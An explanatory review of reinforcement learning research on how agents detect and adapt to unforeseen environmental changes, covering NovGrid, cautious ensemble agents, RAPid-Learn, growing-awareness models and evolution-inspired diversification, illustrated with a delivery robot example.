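Changes for the better are harder to notice, because the old plan still works. The NovGrid toolkit lets researchers test this by changing the rules of a grid world partway through training, without telling the agent when. It includes 11 example changes, which Balloch and colleagues sort by their effect on the length of the shortest solution. A door that now needs two keys increases the length, and a door that needs a different key leaves it unchanged. If a locked door becomes unlocked, the solution gets shorter, but an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching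 the key.

According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis that describes the toolkit, the agent can't see these changes directly and has to experience them. In one example, lava that used to end the episode becomes safe to walk on. An agent that has learned to avoid lava has no reason to step on it again, so it may never discover that the lava is safe.

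*The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Balloch, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends that an agent keep exploring after it has learned its task. If the delivery robot normally crosses both bridges but delivers the local parcel on 5% of trips, it loses an average of only 0.055 per trip and will discover if the local payment changes. The loss is much larger if the exploratory action might destroy the robot.

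NovGrid never changes the agent's actions, observation format or goal. Many of its changes, such as making movement less reliable, therefore alter entries in the transition kernel, and an uncertainty set could in principle include them. The toolkit tests how an agent responds to a change it wasn't prepared for, but not what it does when it needs an action it doesn't have.

### Limiting the damage

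An agent that recognises something as unfamiliar still has to decide what to do. Lehman and colleagues point out that image classifiers designed to recognise unfamiliar categories don't solve this problem. Designers often write a response by hand that is meant to be safe, such as telling a robot to stop, but stopping may be dangerous if the robot is on a railway line.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that works out for itself which actions are cautious. In the simplest task, the agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. The first ten correspond to the digits 0 to 9 and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh represents asking for help and always gives 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters and gets no further feedback.

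An ordinary agent estimates the reward for each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. This works badly for a picture of a shoe, because overestimating the reward for just one of the ten digits can be enough to make the agent choose that digit instead of asking for help. A single network trained this way asked for help with fewer than 2% of the pictures of clothes.

The cautious agent instead uses many networks, each with a different random start and a different order of training examples. They all fit the digits well, so they largely agree about them, but they disagree about which digit a shoe resembles. They do agree that the eleventh action pays 0.25, because it paid the same for every training picture. The agent then improves its policy in 100 rounds:

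1. Draw N networks and compute how well the current policy would do according to each.
2. Keep the k networks that predict the lowest reward.
3. Shift the policy towards the actions that those k networks, on average, rate more highly.

Setting k equal to N gives an average over all the networks, and a smaller ratio of k to N makes the agent more cautious. Suppose one network in ten predicts a bad result for an action. A draw of 20 includes at least one such network 88% of the time, so an agent that uses the worst of the 20 predictions will usually take the bad result into account, while averaging all 20 would give it less weight.

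The most cautious version, which used the worst of 20, asked for help with fewer than 2% of the familiar digits. When the experimenters computed a separate policy for each unfamiliar picture, it asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. Most of the letters it tried to classify, such as "o" and "s", resemble digits.

When the experimenters computed one policy for all the pictures of clothes together, it asked for help with only 29% of them. A network then counts as one of the worst only if it predicts low rewards across the whole collection, so a very low prediction for one shoe may have little effect. In the Lavaland experiments on inferred rewards, the robot was also more cautious when it chose the worst reward separately at each step.

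The next task has no action for asking for help. Choosing digit a earns a + 1 if it is correct and loses (a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. Choosing 0 wins 1 or loses about 0.22, while choosing 9 wins 10 or loses about 1.22. If all ten digits are equally likely, every choice has the same average reward, −0.1. Choosing a low digit is cautious because it limits the loss, and the agent has to learn this from its rewards. On unfamiliar clothes, the more cautious versions chose lower digits. In another task, help was available only when a signal was on. The cautious agents asked for help when the signal was on and chose low digits when it was off.

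The last task is a simple driving game in which a car gets more reward for driving faster. During training, obstacles appear only beside the road, and hitting one brings a penalty of twice the car's speed. In the test, they also appear on the road. The ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks predicted a penalty for hitting obstacles on the road too, and this was enough to slow the cautious agents down.

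This caution depends on the agent having enough ordinary experience to learn which of its actions is dependable. The experimenters repeated the first task with some noise in the rewards and only 1% of the training pictures. Using the worst few networks then no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks hadn't learned that asking for help always gives about the same reward. With 10% of the pictures, the effect on asking for help was even stronger than with all of them.

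The method also assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead and is uncertain only about the rewards. A raised bridge breaks this assumption because driving onto it no longer leads to the island. Even if the robot treated the danger as a possible loss of payment, it would fall back on the local parcel, whose payment has always been reliable. That choice is right if a bridge is up but wrong if the local customer has just moved away. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested the method only on problems small enough to compute the policy's value exactly, and left uncertain transitions to future work.

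### Learning a replacement skill

After limiting the damage, the agent can try to recover its old performance. Often only one step has stopped working, so relearning the whole task would waste most of what the agent has learned. RAPid-Learn keeps the old plan and uses reinforcement learning only to get past the failed step.

The learner gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching any state from which the agent can continue its plan. It loses 350 if it achieves the missing effect but has used up materials it needs later, so that no plan leads to the pogo stick any more. It loses 1 for every other step. When the learner succeeds often enough, the agent stores the new skill and uses it whenever the same action fails again.

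In the hardest test, the agent could get rubber only from a new kind of tree. It had to stand one block away, place the tap next to the tree and extract the rubber. The agent's written descriptions had no term for "one block away", so the planner couldn't have found this solution. The learner discovered it by trying individual moves. Getting the rubber led to a second failure later in the plan, which the agent also had to learn to overcome.

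Goel and colleagues compared several ways of exploring. In the guided version shown in the table, the learner favours the failed action and any new actions, especially those it has tried least, and sometimes begins by walking to a new object. The unguided version explores at random. The transfer method starts from a policy trained on the old task and retrains it on the changed one. Each entry gives the average number of steps needed to adapt, then the success rate after adapting.

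| Change | Guided learner | Unguided learner | Transfer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber comes only from a new tree | 28,500 (95%) | 37,300 (91%) | Did not converge |
| Axe needed and table on fire, tools already in hand | 4,020 (97%) | 6,930 (98%) | 176,000 (93%) |
| Axe needed, lying somewhere in the arena | 2,350 (95%) | 1,490 (84%) | 98,000 (90%) |
| Table on fire, water somewhere in the arena | 8,610 (98%) | 5,120 (98%) | 167,000 (90%) |
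| Trees give planks instead of logs | 6,820 (86%) | 1,720 (96%) | 68,600 (93%) |

Keeping the plan and learning only the missing step made adaptation at least ten times faster on every test where the transfer method succeeded at all. The benefit of guidance is less clear, because the guided learner was faster on only two of the five tests, and results varied so much between runs that some differences may be due to chance. On the last test, the guided learner also ended with a lower success rate than the transfer method.

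The experimenters gave the agent more help than a robot would get in a city. When they added an axe, they also added "select axe" to the agent's available actions, and its sensors reported the axe as a new type of object. The agent only had to learn how to use an action it had been given, not invent one. The delivery robot could learn to wait at a raised bridge this way only if standing still were already one of its commands.

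The agent also practised in a world that reset after every attempt, so it could return to the failed step and try something else thousands of times. A robot that drove off a raised bridge might get only one attempt, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that practice is far more expensive for physical robots. Their agent also responds only to changes that make its plan fail, so it would ignore a new ferry if its existing route still worked.

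### Adding new states to the model

A stored skill solves the immediate problem, but an agent that plans with values also needs a value for the new situation so that it can decide whether to avoid it in future. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) develops a model of "growing awareness" for this problem. The agent starts with a list of some of the states in its environment and permanently adds any unlisted state it reaches.

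The agent has no information about the new state, so it first estimates its value as the average value of the states it knows. It also averages each action's value over the known states, and it chooses the action with the highest average when it first reaches the new state.

The delivery robot example shows why this gives no protection. Suppose the robot knows the depot and the island, and each bridge fails with probability 0.1. At either place, the robot can either continue or stop and collect the payment there.

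| State | Go on | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 8.1 | 7 |
| Island | 9 | 7.5 |
| Average, used for an unknown state | 8.55 | 7.25 |

When the robot first meets a raised bridge, it continues because continuing has usually been better. The resulting accident is its first evidence that this was a mistake. If the accident costs only the payment for one trip, the robot can learn from it and stop at the raised bridge in future. It then earns 7.77 per trip on average, the same as when the engineer added this state by hand. If the accident destroys a robot worth 1,000, it takes about 1,300 trips to recover that loss from the extra earnings over always delivering the local parcel.

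Zhu and colleagues chose the average as a neutral starting point for a state the agent knows nothing about, and they prove that this choice preserves a property their learning algorithm needs. The algorithm keeps an upper limit on the value of every state and prefers actions whose limit is high. If an action turns out worse than its limit, the agent lowers the limit. But if the limit is too low, the agent may avoid a good action and never correct its mistake.

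To make the average a valid upper limit, Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known state. They call this the homeland condition. It may suit a spacecraft leaving a comfortable planet, but an engineer can't check it for states she hasn't thought of. A new customer who pays 20 would violate it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that starting new states at any fixed fraction of the average can make the upper limit invalid, so a designer who gives unknown states a low value out of caution loses the guarantee.

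The guarantee concerns the agent's regret, added up over all its episodes. With S states in all, A actions, T episodes and H steps per episode, the regret grows no faster than

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The first two terms already apply to the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues adapted, and the last is the price of the unknown states. Since every term grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

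Zhu and colleagues describe their bound as comparable with the best bounds for agents that know all the states. Its growth with T is comparable, but its last term can be much larger than its first. The last term is larger whenever H exceeds A/S, which is true of any episode of two or more steps unless there are more actions than states. With 50 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the last term is ten times the first. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can't lose more than 10 per episode whatever it does. Leaving out the constants, the bound improves on this limit only after about 700,000 episodes.

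The proof also assumes that any action in any state can lead directly to every other state. For a million episodes of ten steps each and 95% confidence, each of these transitions must have a probability of at least about 0.04%. This ensures that the agent soon discovers the unknown states. But it means that a robot lying in the river always has some chance of being back at the depot one step later, so no accident can be permanent. Lehman and colleagues criticise a similar assumption in algorithms that maximise long-run average reward, because surviving unknown situations often depends on avoiding mistakes that can't be undone.

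Two other assumptions limit what the agent can learn. Every episode starts from the same known state, and the list of actions never changes. The robot can add a raised bridge to its list of states but can't add waiting to its list of actions, even though waiting would bring its average to 8.1. The agent must also recognise when it has returned to a state it has already added. This is easy with a list of places, but if each camera image counts as a separate state, almost every state is new.

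### Broad training as an alternative

Developers can train an agent on so many situations that few things surprise it, instead of giving it special methods for handling surprises. Large language models have shown how much this can achieve. Lehman and colleagues call this approach anticipate-and-train. Developers collect varied problems, add others they expect to arise, train a model on all of them, and deploy it.

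Developers can also use meta-learning to train an agent to adapt. The agent practises on many related tasks and learns to work out quickly which one it is facing. Lehman and colleagues object that this rewards the agent for identifying a familiar type of task and applying a practised solution, so it needn't learn how to solve a type that was missing from its training.

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues gave two examples of problems that broad training had not convincingly solved. One was ARC, a set of puzzles that each have their own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. They noted that the puzzles had stumped language models until recently. The other was driving, where they thought it exceedingly ambitious to train a car only in the United States and expect it to drive in Britain without further training, though human drivers regularly make that switch, if uncomfortably.

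A broadly trained model's success on the ARC puzzles is evidence that it can learn unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that it can handle surprises during deployment. Developers know the puzzle format and can prepare for it, even if they haven't seen the puzzles used for scoring. The model also doesn't have to detect that a puzzle's rule is unfamiliar, and a wrong answer only lowers its score. A delivery robot has to detect a change before it can adapt, and its mistakes may be permanent.

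If a company collects British driving data or maps British streets before launching in Britain, its success shows that engineers can adapt the system, but not that a policy trained only in the United States can drive there. To judge a company's claim that its cars work in a new country, readers need to know how much local data it used, whether a person supervised the car, and how often that person took over. A car that needs a few weeks of local training may be a good commercial product, but it wouldn't meet the challenge that Lehman and colleagues set.

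### Diversification and selection by survival

Lehman and colleagues propose a different approach, modelled on biological evolution. A population contains many ways of living, which they treat as bets about the future. When conditions change, some fail and others survive, and new variations arise from the survivors, so nobody has to predict the change. Zebra mussels, for example, evolved in Europe but thrived in the North American Great Lakes after ships carried them there.

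Lehman and colleagues attribute the robustness of evolved species to four conditions. Organisms survive only if their lineage persists, and the population keeps producing new variations. Each species' adaptations create new problems for others. The search is also open-ended, so evolution can change the way animals learn as well as what they do. They contrast this with reinforcement learning, where researchers usually fix the learning algorithm and search for a single best policy.

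A small fleet of delivery robots can show the main benefit. Suppose six robots cross both bridges and four deliver local parcels. In normal conditions, they earn an average of 7.66 per trip, compared with 8.1 if all ten crossed. If the first bridge closes permanently, a fleet that only crosses earns nothing, while the mixed fleet still earns 2.8 on average and the company can switch the other six robots to local deliveries. If the local customer leaves instead, the mixed fleet earns 4.86 and the company can switch the other four robots to crossing, so it doesn't need to know in advance which event will happen.

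This protection depends on how different the policies are. Ten robots that cross a bridge at slightly different speeds would all fail if it closed. Lehman and colleagues similarly note that hundreds of self-driving cars running copies of one policy might fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

They suggest several ways to try the idea in reinforcement learning. One is to use an existing algorithm that finds many different solutions to the same task, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or generated by a language model. Another is to let agents create problems for one another in a shared simulated world. They also suggest training competing language models on data in the order people produced it, so that later events test what the models learned from earlier ones.

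Lehman and colleagues don't report an experiment that tests these proposals. To their knowledge, nobody had tried to solve the problem of unforeseen change directly through open-ended search. Related algorithms had helped agents handle harder versions of familiar tasks, but not new kinds of task. The main evidence for the proposals is therefore the history of life, and it's uncertain how much of life's success a much smaller artificial system could reproduce.

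Survival is also weak evidence of robustness to rare events. A policy that would fail in a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years. Trilobites survived for more than 200 million years before they died out. To get better evidence, a company would have to watch many different policies for a long time or create the rare events itself in a simulator. But a simulator contains only the events that a person or a program has put there. Lehman and colleagues concede that training directly on imagined scenarios is still a form of anticipate-and-train.

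Policies that survive a change may still be harmful. A delivery robot, for example, might last longer by forcing its way past pedestrians. Someone still has to decide which behaviour is acceptable and remove policies that rely on unacceptable behaviour to survive.

Failed bets do the most harm when they are irreversible. Evolution eliminates bad bets through the deaths of organisms and the ends of lineages. In the robot fleet, six machines may fall into the water before the company learns that the bridge has changed. For self-driving cars, the failures could include fatal crashes. There are no survivors to learn from if one failure destroys the whole fleet or harms everyone who depends on it.

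A company can limit the damage from common faults by trying each new policy on one robot first. But a fault that destroys a robot once in every 1,000 trips has a 37% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000 trips. If the company then installs the policy on 100 robots that each make one trip a day, it will lose a robot about every ten days until someone finds the cause.
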